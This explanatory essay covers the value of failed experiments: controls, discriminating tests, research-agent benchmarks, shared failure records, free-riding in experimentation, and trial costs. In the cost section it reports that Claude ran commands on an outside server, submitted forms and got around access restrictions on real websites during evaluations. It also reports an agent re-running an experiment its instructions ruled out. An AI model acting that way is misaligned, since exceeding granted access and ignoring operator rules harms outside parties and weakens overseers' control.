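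Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking them apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Automated laboratories are often closer to the watchmaker because they can test parts of an experiment separately. They can run the dispenser with dye, the code on a solved problem or the sensor on a reference sample, though each check relies on its own assumptions.

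A laboratory learns more about a process from a failed trial when it has good reason to trust its equipment. Suppose a factory's trial passes only if the process works and the equipment is sound, and that the two are independent. Before the trial, the process has a 60% chance of working. If there is a 10% chance that the equipment is faulty, a failure lowers the chance that the process works to 13%. If there is a 50% chance that the equipment is faulty, the same failure lowers it only to 43% and raises the chance of a fault to 71%.

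Running a *positive control*, a sample or method already known to work, through the same equipment can then largely settle whether the equipment or the new process caused the failure. If the factory's old process passes, the equipment is sound and the new process is at fault. If the old process fails too, the equipment is at fault, and the chance that the new process works returns to 60%, as if the trial had never happened. After a failure on the suspect equipment, the factory would otherwise go back to its old process, worth 50. There is a 71% chance that the control reveals an equipment fault, which would make the new process worth 60 again, so running the control is worth about 7 of the factory's units.

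Other controls rule out other explanations for a failure. A *negative control* omits the treatment to measure the background. A *procedural control* repeats the same steps without the active ingredient, in case the handling itself causes the effect. Changing one thing at a time also helps isolate the cause. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent that changes its method, dataset and settings together has only observed a difference, without learning which change caused it. The survey finds that few agents check whether a comparison was clean.

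Without such checks, an agent can keep revising the wrong part of the bundle. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that ran a simulation of atoms and supplied a directory where the program needed a file. The agent blamed the resulting "lost atoms" error on the heating rate and revised none of its six hypotheses through three errors.

### Tests that separate the explanations

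A *discriminating test* gives different results depending on which rival explanation is true. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents find and use such tests. They built 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and watch three visible traits. It then had to name the fault, and then propose a change to restore the healthy traits.

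In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. Seven models, all now superseded, ran 420 sessions. Where rival explanations could be told apart, 24.1% of the experiments that agents chose did so, compared with 19.2% for random choice. At least one such experiment preceded the diagnosis in 91% of sessions, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested a gene in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted the gene. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named the gene, and its proposed change restored the healthy traits even though the diagnosis was wrong.

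Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records to find where the reasoning failed. The models picked the right explanation 88% to 100% of the time when the records included what each rival explanation predicted, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. They were better at comparing the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio than at estimating them.

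The models also had trouble identifying a ratio of 1. In some cases the two explanations' predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, so the result could not favor either. Only 30% to 53% of answers in these cases were correct, depending on the model. When the models were wrong, they usually chose the explanation whose prediction was numerically closer to the result.

In one study, agents that had pushed the causal gene both up and down diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that had pushed it in only one direction. Seeing both effects probably makes the evidence easier to interpret, but agents that already suspect the right gene may also test it more thoroughly, and the study cannot separate these two explanations. Agents in other settings also commonly skip the test that would distinguish between possible causes. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) lists accepting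 a mechanism without such a test as one of its three main types of failed run.

A test chosen to discriminate between explanations can separate only those that someone has thought of. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked two models to find the equation behind some data. The true curve had a narrow peak covering 7% of one input's range, and the starting data included no points from it. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposed equations and chose two new points to measure. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly measured where its best equations gave different predictions. These equations were all smooth curves that gave similar predictions in the gap where the peak lay, so the model measured inside the peak in only 1 of 32 trials and solved none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the differences less closely, measured inside the peak in 19 trials and solved 7. Choosing points at random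 would have reached the peak in 82% of trials.

GPT-6.1 Sol's tests did not even separate the smooth curves well. Its top three equations typically differed by at most 0.68 times the noise in a single measurement, so most results had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favored one equation over another. Cang recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps and concentrating later ones around anything odd. The evidence comes from one artificial equation, and the agents could not run code, but the mechanism should apply wherever all the candidates share a mistake. Furlong's rover guards against shared mistakes by tracking the chance that none of its maps is right.

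### A count of informative failures

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, provides one of the few counts of how often a failed experiment is informative in practice. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team. For each experiment, the proposing agent set a success criterion in advance, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would meet it. The agent then ranked its five proposals. One run produced nothing, which left 415 experiments. A separate agent attempted all of them, regardless of rank, and 412 yielded a result.

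Running every proposed experiment matters because a laboratory normally runs only those it expects to work, and never learns what the rejected ones would have shown.

Model auditors found 369 of the experiments sound, meaning that they followed the plan and produced valid evidence. Of these, 135 met their criterion and 234 failed. Three model reviewers then judged what each result implied about the hypothesis. They found 50% of the sound failures informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and 20% of the sound successes inconclusive. A success was more likely to be informative than a failure, but failures were common enough to account for slightly more of the informative results, about 117 against at most 108.

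Whether an experiment failed also depended on how strict a threshold the agent set. Four agents tested the same idea from one paper, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but the three experiments that required a difference of 5 points succeeded and the one that required 8 failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the cautious end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did so, and 52% of theirs succeeded. Comparing these models by failure rate would therefore penalize the stricter ones.

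Kanke scored the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, a modest improvement on the 0.240 from using the average success rate on the other papers as the forecast. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the plans did about as well as the agent that had done the reading and designed the experiments.

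The agents tended to rank likely successes first. Their top choices met the criterion 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. The top choice was also the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well. Preferring likely successes can be reasonable, since successes gave clearer evidence in this study, but it is a mistake when a success is so likely that it would change nobody's plans. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them.

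Models, not humans, judged what was sound, valuable and informative, and two of the three auditors were also models under study. As a check, Kanke had another model plant one defect in each of ten finished experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the ten originals, but they agreed poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan. The 50% figure comes from inexpensive computer experiments in one field and is best read as a rough indication that a good share of failed experiments carry evidence.

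### How far a failure reaches

Even a sound and informative failure is evidence only against what the trial tested. Prime Intellect found that a negative result in its runs applied only to the recipe the agent had tried. Weaker models missed this, and dropped whole families of methods after one seed or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs.

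Simple arithmetic supports the stronger models' tendency to keep trying a family of methods after a failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the family contains something useful and that, if it does, one recipe in ten works. A single failed recipe has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for the family and lowers the chance from 50% to 47%. Ten independent failures lower it to 26%. If one bug caused all ten, they provide no more evidence than a single failure, and may provide none.

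A change that failed once can also work later, when other parts of the setup have changed. Opus 5 retried a setting that had not helped before, this time under a new recipe, and set a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone, and one late pair saved 31 steps. Fable 5 got the best result of any agent, going from 3,290 steps to 2,726, though the human record is 2,600. These accounts come from reading the agents' logs, and Prime Intellect did not count how often each habit occurred. Two runs of the same model also differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little.

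Cheng (2026), in *From Experiments to Decisions*, traced such overreach through the records of a competition with 400 tasks, in which agents had to write programs that transformed colored grids using as few resources as possible. One task was to fill a small grid with its most common color. An agent searched for a program with the lowest resource use and found none. It also reported that including a single extra number could not help, because that would only rescale the result. This argument seems right for exact arithmetic, but computers round very small numbers to zero, and a later program used an extra number to make the scores of the wrong colors small enough to be rounded away. That program passed all 265 stored cases, but it passed none when run with more precise arithmetic that did not round those scores to zero.

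The failed search was still a valid result about the programs it had covered, but the general claim attached to it was a mistake. Cheng shows that the claim gave no one a good reason to discard the winning program, but does not show that it led anyone to do so.

On another task, a program with a cost of 109 failed 94 of 266 cases, and a later program with the same cost passed them all. One wrong output refutes a particular program, but not every program with that cost. A log that records only "cost 109: failed" would mislead the next agent, which is one reason it matters how a laboratory stores its failures.

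Summaries can make a failure seem to rule out more than the evidence supports. In a separate project, on predicting the geology along oil wells, an agent stopped work on a proposal because similar work already existed, and reported that nobody had measured whether the proposal worked. The coordinating agent acknowledged this correctly, but about 51 minutes later it listed the proposal among mechanisms that had been "measured and closed". "Not new", "not measured" and "measured and failed" call for different decisions, and Cheng proposes recording which one applies and what would justify reopening the question. He draws on selected episodes from one operator's projects and has not tested whether such records save effort.

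### When the tester wants a failure

In stress testing, the tester tries to make a system fail. A test of an airline's booking agent succeeds, for example, when the agent charges the wrong card. The hypothesis under test is that the agent handles the situation reliably. A failure is strong evidence against this hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio near zero, because a reliable agent would hardly ever fail.

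*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studied how to allocate a small number of such trials. It used 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, in 70 airline scenarios. Each scenario had a fixed weight for the harm a failure would do, from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action that nobody can undo). The method estimated each scenario's chance of failure from its features and the results so far, and favored scenarios where a failure was both likely and serious.

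With 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86.1% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 24.9% when the trials were spread evenly. Of the 70 scenarios, 24 never failed in any recorded trial. The even spread used 34.2% of its trials on these scenarios, and the adaptive method used 2.8%. The advantage shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 700 trials, the even spread found 81.2% and the adaptive method 99.7%. A simpler rule, which mostly picked the scenario with the highest product of weight and observed failure rate, reached 82.1% with 50 trials.

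These scores, however, measure how many failures a tester finds rather than how much anyone learns from them. If a scenario fails every time, each repeat adds to the total, although by the fifth failure the tester already knows about the fault and needs a repair more than another failure. The tester with perfect foresight earns the maximum by filling all 50 trials with failures of weight 5, which could come from repeating a few scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied or more useful ones. Counting each distinct fault once would come closer to measuring the value of information.

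Searching for failures gives a poor estimate of how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because the tester deliberately picks the worst cases. Scenarios that the search neglects may still be unsafe, even if the agent passed a few trials in them. An agent that fails one time in ten will pass three trials in a row 73% of the time, and it takes 29 trials for the chance of passing them all to fall below 5%.

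## Recording, reusing and sharing failures

To save money, a failed result has to reach someone who still has a decision to make. The failed $500 plate saved the company $200,000 because the people planning the production line saw the result in time. If the result had stayed in the laboratory's computer, the company would have built the line anyway.

The value of a lesson for later trials also depends on whether and how agents use it. Suppose agents propose a plate similar to a failed one four times a year, and the record of the failure could save $500 each time. If agents find the record and act on it half the time, it is worth $1,000 a year. It is worth nothing if nobody opens it, and it can do harm if it leads an agent to drop a good idea.

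Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, likewise treat a trial as valuable when it changes later behavior. Their research agent often stored a useful lesson in a file without passing it to the part of the system that planned the next experiment. They audited the system's files and found eight clear cases of a trial's result leading to a later change, usually one iteration afterwards. The audit shows that someone can check whether a failure had any effect, but it does not show that the design improves research, because they did not compare the system with another.

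### What goes into a record

Hanchun Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested a fuller record. Each record describes what an agent tried, what happened, why it probably failed and what to try instead. It also uses fixed lists to classify where the fault lay, how widely the failure applies, how conclusive it is, whether to retry or abandon the approach, and how much harm ignoring the failure could do.

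A separate agent, the curator, records each failed attempt using its code, output and notes, because the agent that failed may describe the attempt as a near miss. Before proposing an experiment, the next agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason.

Wang tried this on 38 programming tasks drawn from published science, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have overtaken.

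| What the next attempt received | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 12 of 38 | 31.6% | Not given |
| One record of one failure | 14 of 38 | 36.8% | 53,000 |
| Raw code and error output, over three rounds | 17 of 38 | 44.7% | 56,000 |
| One deeper record of three failed rounds | 18 of 38 | 47.4% | 101,000 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of its cost.)

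The differences are small. Agents given one record solved two more tasks than agents that simply retried, and agents given the deeper record solved one more than agents given raw feedback. But the agents with the deeper record had four attempts and those with raw feedback had three, so the extra attempt could explain the extra task.

One task, predicting one person's brain signals from another's, does show how a good record might help. The agent tried three times to train a neural network on a machine without a suitable processor, and every attempt ran out of time. After each failure it saw the raw error output and changed the network's size or training schedule. The curator read all three attempts together, concluded that any such network would be too slow on that machine, and recommended simple linear regression. The next agent followed this advice and passed.

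Writing a record took about 19,000 tokens, roughly as many as one attempt at a task. A record of a failure that used little compute therefore has to prevent more than one later attempt to save tokens overall. When an experiment occupies several GPUs for half a day, the tokens used to write the record hardly matter.

Wang also tested whether records help with new problems. Agents first experimented with several equations for waves and currents and produced 58 records, 43 of them about failures. Other agents then had up to three rounds to simulate each of three new problems. They solved none without records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures.

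Three problems is a small sample, and the records of failures contained more than warnings. In one problem, where a wave meets a sudden step in the current, the successful agent's notes cite a record that named a setting already known to work for exactly the same step. That agent reused part of an answer as well as avoiding a failed approach. A harder test used 30 of the records, a third of them about successes, on a different pair of equations. Agents solved two of four problems with these records and none without them.

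### Repeating known mistakes

The clearest benefit comes from a more ordinary kind of failure, code that crashes. AIDE, the agent that searches a tree of candidate programs, shows each error only to the branch that tries to fix it, so other branches make the same mistake, such as calling a function that the installed software no longer supports. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, gave all branches a shared list of errors. After each crash, the system adds the type of error and the code that caused it, and it adds the fix when another branch finds one. Every later attempt starts with the list.

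AIDE ran ten times on each of nine data-prediction competitions, using GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model. With the list, the share of steps that repeated a known bug fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the number of runs that never produced a valid entry fell from 17 of 90 to zero. Gold medals, which require a score in the top 10% of human competitors, rose from 22 to 38.

Ten of those 16 extra medals came from a single competition, in which AIDE won a medal in every run with the list and in none without it. A second agent, ML-Master, went from 18 medals to 29, and again ten of the 11 extra medals came from one competition. The average benefit is therefore a poor guide to the benefit on any particular task. Au and colleagues also changed the rules so that a branch stops after a timeout, which may account for some of the gain.

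Crashes are well suited to shared records because their causes often stay the same throughout a run. For example, a function missing in one branch is missing in all of them. The record still needs to include the cause. In one experiment, ML-Master's memory marked a program as broken without recording why, and the agent kept trying variants of it.

An agent may repeat a failed experiment even when its instructions clearly explain why it failed. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One of the two systems used had found that 100 passes through the training data led to overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data. The agent's instructions included this reason and a rule against testing 100 passes again. The agent still did so at least six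 times, each time reasoning that circumstances had changed.

Sometimes that is a good reason, as it was when Opus 5 retried an old setting under a new recipe. If a record names the cause of a failure, an agent can check whether that cause still applies, though the agent may not do so.

The computing time lost to such repeats varies widely. On the first system, one run took at most 52 minutes on one GPU, so six repeats would have taken about five hours at most. The other system used around five runs to retry settings it had already recorded as failures. Each of its runs took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, so those repeats took roughly 45 to 95 hours. Chandran and colleagues found that keeping records between runs reduced repeats but did not eliminate them.

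### Lessons that mislead

An agent can also follow its records too readily. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested several memory systems on simulated household tasks, science experiments, a crafting game, everyday tasks in apps and customer service for a shop. They separated the tasks that memory helped an agent solve from those it could solve only without memory, a group that an average score can hide.

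A model acting as judge examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 52% of them to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. Most often the lesson was wrong. In other cases the agent misused a correct lesson, applied it in the wrong situation or overlooked a better one.

Wrong lessons are hard to avoid because a run may involve dozens of actions but produce only one result, success or failure. Whoever writes the lesson has to guess which action was responsible. This is the Duhem-Quine problem again, but here the guess goes into a file and may influence hundreds of later tasks.

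Lee and colleagues compared lessons from successful and failed runs in two of the simulated environments. Agents did better with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and best with both. But when agents received only the lessons, without the runs behind them, lessons from failures also led them to fail the most tasks they could already solve (9.3% of those tasks in one environment and 9.4% in the other).

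Those figures should be compared with a baseline, because agents sometimes fail a familiar task by chance. Across all the environments, agents without memory failed 9.7% of previously solved tasks when they retried them. Agents with lessons from failures were therefore no less reliable than that overall average, although the average may not apply to these two environments.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues tested linking each lesson to a full record of the run it came from. They instructed the agent to open that record when a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another lesson or came from a failure. In the crafting game, for example, one lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. An agent with only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed, while an agent with access to the records found a run in which the method had worked, and succeeded.

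Across all the environments, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to their sources. The links raised the cost of each task by about 17%, but they also reduced the failure rate on previously solved tasks from 6.5% to 4.5%. A summary takes less work to read than a full record, but keeping both is worthwhile, particularly for failures.

### Failed reactions as data

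Chemists used old failures well before research agents existed. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College published a study in *Nature* based on a decade of laboratory notebooks. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes how they collected nearly 4,000 attempts to grow crystals containing vanadium and selenium, many of them unpublished failures, and trained a program on them to predict which conditions would produce crystals. With ingredients new to the laboratory, the program's suggestions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those of experienced chemists.

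A program given only successes has no examples of conditions that do not work, so the failures were probably important. The comparison does not show how important they were, because the program was compared with people rather than with a program given only successes.

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, came closer to testing this. They trained a model to predict reaction products with and without 748 failures, which came from calculations rather than a laboratory. With only 22 successes in the training data, the model's accuracy on successful reactions was 54.9% without the failures and 58.6% with them. With 220 successes, it was 68.5% without the failures and 63.2% with them. On a second dataset, from real experiments, accuracy was slightly higher with failures in both cases. The two versions of the model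 used different training methods, so the failures may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that failures are most useful as training data when successes are scarce.

Old records are also limited because they cover only what people chose to try. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (*Nature*, 2019) examined unpublished records, including 557 reactions that three students ran over three years. The students' choices of acidity and quantities showed signs of bias. Collecting more data from their notebooks would not show what happens under conditions they consistently avoided.

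A reaction that fails under one set of conditions may work under another. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* describes 11 pairs of ingredients that had failed to react properly in earlier experiments. A model suggested four new sets of conditions for each pair, and at least one worked for 10 of the 11. Six of the pairs had previously failed under just one set of conditions. A database that listed these pairs only as "does not react" would have discouraged chemists from trying other conditions.

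Many such failures never reach a shared database. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* describes the lack of published failures as a continuing obstacle and calls for incentives to share them. Writing up a failed reaction takes a chemist's time but mostly benefits other laboratories.

### Waiting for someone else to fail

Sharing results more freely can discourage organizations from running experiments themselves. Suppose five factories with different owners are considering the same new process, which will work for all of them or for none. Each starts with a prior of 0.6, so the trial described earlier is worth 13 to each. If it costs 30, no factory will pay for it alone, although it is worth 65 to the five together. If it costs 10, any of them would run it if it were the only factory. But when results are shared, a factory that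 runs the trial gains 3, while one that waits for another factory's result gains 13, so each has an incentive to wait, which economists call *free-riding*.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) modelled how this develops over time in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Several parties, such as health authorities trying a new drug or oil companies exploring a new area, each divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one. The risky option either never pays or pays at random moments, in which case it is better on average than the safe one. It is the same type for all parties, and they see each other's results. The first success shows everyone that the risky option pays, and until then they grow more doubtful the longer it is tried without success.

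If N parties cooperate, they should stop when the probability that the risky option is good falls to

p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is the payoff from the safe option, g is the average payoff from a good risky option, and μ is the yearly discount rate divided by the number of successes a year that one party would get from a good option. The threshold falls as N rises, because a success benefits more parties.

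Suppose a safe process is worth 50 a year, and a new one, if it works, is worth 100 a year and gives each laboratory an average of one success a year. With a discount rate of 10%, μ is 0.1. A laboratory on its own should give up when the probability that the new process works falls to 8.3%, while ten cooperating laboratories should continue until it falls to 1%. If the probability starts at 50%, the single laboratory should give up after 2.4 years without a success. The ten should give up after a combined 4.6 laboratory-years, which they can complete in under six months. If the process does work, the single laboratory has a 9% chance of abandoning it by mistake, and the ten have a 1% chance.

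When ten laboratories each pursue their own interest, they lose most of this advantage. Keller and colleagues show that if all ten behave alike and respond only to the current probability, they stop at the same 8.3% as a laboratory on its own. Their combined work is no more than 2.4 laboratory-years, and adding laboratories doesn't raise that limit. They also work slowly, because each waits for the others. The formulas imply that by the time the probability has fallen to 30%, all ten together put in only about 0.4 of one laboratory's full effort, while a laboratory on its own would still be working on the new process full time.

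The laboratories do better if they take turns. If they switch more and more often as they become less optimistic, they can gather nearly as much evidence as they would by cooperating, but still too slowly.

Free-riding is a strong temptation, but other models show that it is not inevitable. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), one success does not settle the question, so a party may run extra trials in the hope of encouraging others to continue. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and colleagues, 2019) shows that self-interested parties can reach the efficient outcome if payoffs also fluctuate continuously and strategies can depend on more than the current probability.

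### Drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) looked for this kind of waiting in the oil industry. They studied tracts of seabed in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government leased to companies between 1954 and 1980. A company had five years to start exploratory drilling or lose its lease. Unsuccessful exploration could cost millions of dollars, and only half of the explored tracts proved worth developing. Neighboring tracts often had similar geology, so a company could learn a lot from a neighbor's well without paying for it.

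Hendricks and Porter model the wait as a *war of attrition*, in which each side loses by delaying but gains if the other side acts first. Let V be the expected profit from drilling now, W the expected profit if the neighbor drills first, and β the value today of a dollar received next quarter. A company is indifferent between drilling and waiting when the neighbor's chance of drilling this quarter is

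q = (1 − β)V / (β(W − V))

With invented values of 10 for V, 14 for W and 0.98 for β, q is about 5%. If each company drills with that probability every quarter, there is a 14% chance that neither has drilled by the start of the lease's final quarter. Waiting is then no longer useful, so both drill at the same time and neither learns from the other.

The records fit this pattern. Among tracts still unexplored, the share drilled each quarter started high, fell over the following years, and rose sharply just before the leases ran out. Companies that had bid the most for their tracts tended to drill early. Later, the decision to drill depended less on the size of the bid and more on the results of nearby wells.

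Hendricks and Porter found that the timing of drilling was almost the same in small, medium and large areas, which suggests that the companies were not coordinating. Companies that coordinated would have drilled one well at a time and studied each result before deciding about the next, so they would have finished sooner in areas with fewer tracts.

Some of the waiting was worthwhile. Of the leases sold between 1954 and 1969, 29% expired before anyone drilled a well, and the analysis suggests that companies were often right to give up on them, partly because of what nearby wells had shown. There is also some evidence that companies delayed less where their holdings in an area were unequal. A company with many tracts can apply what it learns from a dry well to its other tracts, so it has less reason to wait for a neighbor to drill. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that runs many research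 agents, if each agent can use what the others have learned.

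## What an exploratory trial costs

Whether a company drills, waits or gives up depends as much on the price of a well as on what the company could learn from it. The examples so far have mostly given each trial a single price, such as $500 for a plate. Real trials have several kinds of cost, and a budget usually records only the ones that are invoiced.

### The parts of the cost

| Part | How to measure it |
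|---|---|
| Money and compute | Invoices, or processor hours at the rental price |
| Time | Days of delay × what a day's delay costs |
| Scarce material | Value of the material in its best other use |
| Wear or loss of equipment | Replacement cost spread over the trials it usually survives |
| Forgone return | What the best known option would have earned, minus what the trial earns |
| Human checking | Staff hours × cost per hour |
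| Harm to others | What the people affected lose, whoever pays |
| Loss of future options | Value of the choices open before the trial, minus the value of those left after it |

Money is the easiest cost to measure, but counting trials doesn't measure it, because even similar trials can differ widely in price. In *Cost-Aware Near-Optimal Policy Learning*, He-Yueya, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied letters that urge people to vote. They priced a plain letter at 50 cents, one showing the household's own voting record at $2.50, and one that also shows the neighbors' records at $10.

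Delay often costs more than computing. In the optimizer task, Claude Opus 5.5 took about 15 hours longer than a careful engineer would have. If several people were waiting for the answer, that delay could easily cost more than the $520 of GPU time.

The purchase price of scarce material is a poor guide to what a laboratory loses by using it. A laboratory loses nothing by using a reagent today that expires tomorrow, whatever it paid for it. The last gram of a discontinued material may be worth far more than its old price.

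The forgone return depends on the prior. Suppose the factory's known process earns 50 a year, and the factory runs the new process on its production line for a month. At a prior of 0.4, the new process would earn 40 a year on average, so the month costs about 0.8 in lost earnings. At a prior of 0.6, it would earn 60 a year on average, so the month brings in slightly more than the known process.

The cost of human checking is easy to overlook because salaried staff are paid the same whether or not they are checking results. Checking a 384-well plate that a robot filled overnight can take most of someone's week, since even five minutes per well adds up to 32 hours. Failures usually take longer to check than successes because somebody has to find out what went wrong.

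A trial's budget is most likely to omit harm to others, because whoever runs the trial does not bear it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted forms it should not have and got around access restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable, and dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

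The costs in the table can overlap. If a laboratory's own GPUs would otherwise have run a profitable job, the laboratory should count either their rental price or the lost profit, but not both.

### Fixed costs and failure costs

A laboratory pays for reagents whatever happens, but it pays to unclog the dispenser only if the plate goes wrong. The net value of a trial therefore has two cost terms:

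net value = V − c − q × d

Here V is the value of the trial before its result is known, c is the fixed cost, q is the probability of failure and d is the average extra cost of a failure. If failures come in several kinds, each kind needs its own q and d. For a rover, drilling an empty hole is a failure with almost no extra cost, but getting stuck may end the mission.

The company considering a $200,000 production line has a 10% chance of losing the whole amount because the cheap ingredient doesn't work. If the ingredient works, the line makes a profit of $100,000. (These numbers are invented too.) The company could first run a $20 simulation, which predicts failure for 60% of ingredients that don't work and 10% of those that do. It would predict failure 15% of the time, and the ingredient would then have a 40% chance of not working. Building the line after such a prediction would lose $20,000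 on average, so the company would drop the plan and avoid that loss. The simulation is therefore worth 15% of $20,000, or $3,000.

The laboratory plate is reliable, so it is worth $20,000, as before. If it fails, a technician spends a day cleaning the dispenser and looking for faults, which costs $1,500.

For the third case, suppose a robot submarine's dive under a glacier costs $80,000 in ship time. The measurements are worth $300,000 per dive on average, including dives from which the submarine never returns. Each dive has a 3% chance of losing the submarine, which would mean a loss of $5 million in equipment and future dives.

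| | Simulation | Laboratory plate | Dive under ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the trial | $3,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Fixed cost | $20 | $500 | $80,000 |
| Probability of failure | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Extra cost of a failure | $0 | $1,500 | $5,000,000 |
| Net value | $2,980 | $19,350 | $70,000 |

The dive's expected failure cost, $150,000, is almost twice its fixed cost, so the decision depends mainly on the chance of loss. The net value is negative if that chance exceeds about 4.3%. Past experience may not be enough to tell whether it does. A submarine with a 3% chance of loss per dive completes 20 dives safely 54% of the time, and one with a 5% chance does so 36% of the time.

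The extra cost of a failure can also be negative. For example, stopping a losing optimizer early saves the cost of finishing its run.

The net values in the table cannot be added together across trials. If the company is going to run the plate anyway, the simulation adds no value, because the plate will settle the question whatever the simulation predicted. The company should run the plate even after the simulation predicts success, because there is still a 4.7% chance that the ingredient does not work, so the plate is worth about $9,400.

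If the plate cost $12,000 in all, the simulation would be useful. The company would run the plate only if the simulation predicted a failure, and would gain $10,180 on average after costs, compared with $8,000 from running the plate every time.

### Information per dollar

A simple rule for choosing among trials with different prices is to pick the one with the most expected information per dollar. He-Yueya and colleagues tested versions of this rule in two simulations. One used records of 180,002 Michigan voters to learn which letter, if any, to send each voter. The other used court cases from Santa Clara County, California, to learn whether to offer each defendant a ride to court at $5 a mile, a transit voucher at $7.50, or nothing. In the court simulation, information meant the expected reduction in uncertainty about which option would be best for the defendant.

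The researchers measured how much each method spent before its choices came within a given distance of the best possible ones. The methods that accounted for price reached the same quality for less money. Of the methods designed to learn from as few trials as possible, the only one in the voting test and two of the three in the court test cost more than choosing at random. In the voting test, the method that ignored prices often chose the most informative trials, such as the $10 letters, when cheaper ones would have provided nearly as much information per person. He-Yueya and colleagues assumed the prices and gave them to the methods in advance, so the results do not cover trials whose cost is uncertain.

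Ranking trials by value per dollar can also favor the wrong one. The $20 simulation returns $150 of value per dollar and the laboratory plate about $31, but the plate leaves the company much better off and makes the simulation pointless. Ratios work best for spreading a limited budget over many small trials. For a single large decision, the company should compare the net values of whole plans, such as running only the plate, or running the simulation first and then the plate if the simulation predicts failure.

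Physics also sets a minimum price for information. Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, treats each trial as a cycle in which a system measures something, updates its beliefs and erases its working memory for the next round. Measuring takes energy in proportion to the information gained, and erasing takes energy in proportion to the entropy of the recorded result, meaning how unpredictable it was. The information from a series of trials then satisfies

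information ≤ min(H, W / kT − sum of the entropies of the results)

where H is the initial uncertainty about the question, W is the energy spent, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. (Information and entropy are in natural units here. One bit is about 0.69 of them.)

When energy is scarce, the second term is the limit. Noise lowers it further, because erasing a noisy result takes energy even for the part that carries no information about the question. The factory's trial at a prior of 0.4 supplies 0.38 bits of information, but its result has an entropy of about 1 bit, so at least 72% of the minimum energy goes to erasing the result. Even a noiseless trial uses half of the minimum energy for erasing, because a result cannot carry more information than its own entropy. When energy is plentiful, the limit is H, and once the system reaches it, more trials have nothing left to teach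 it.

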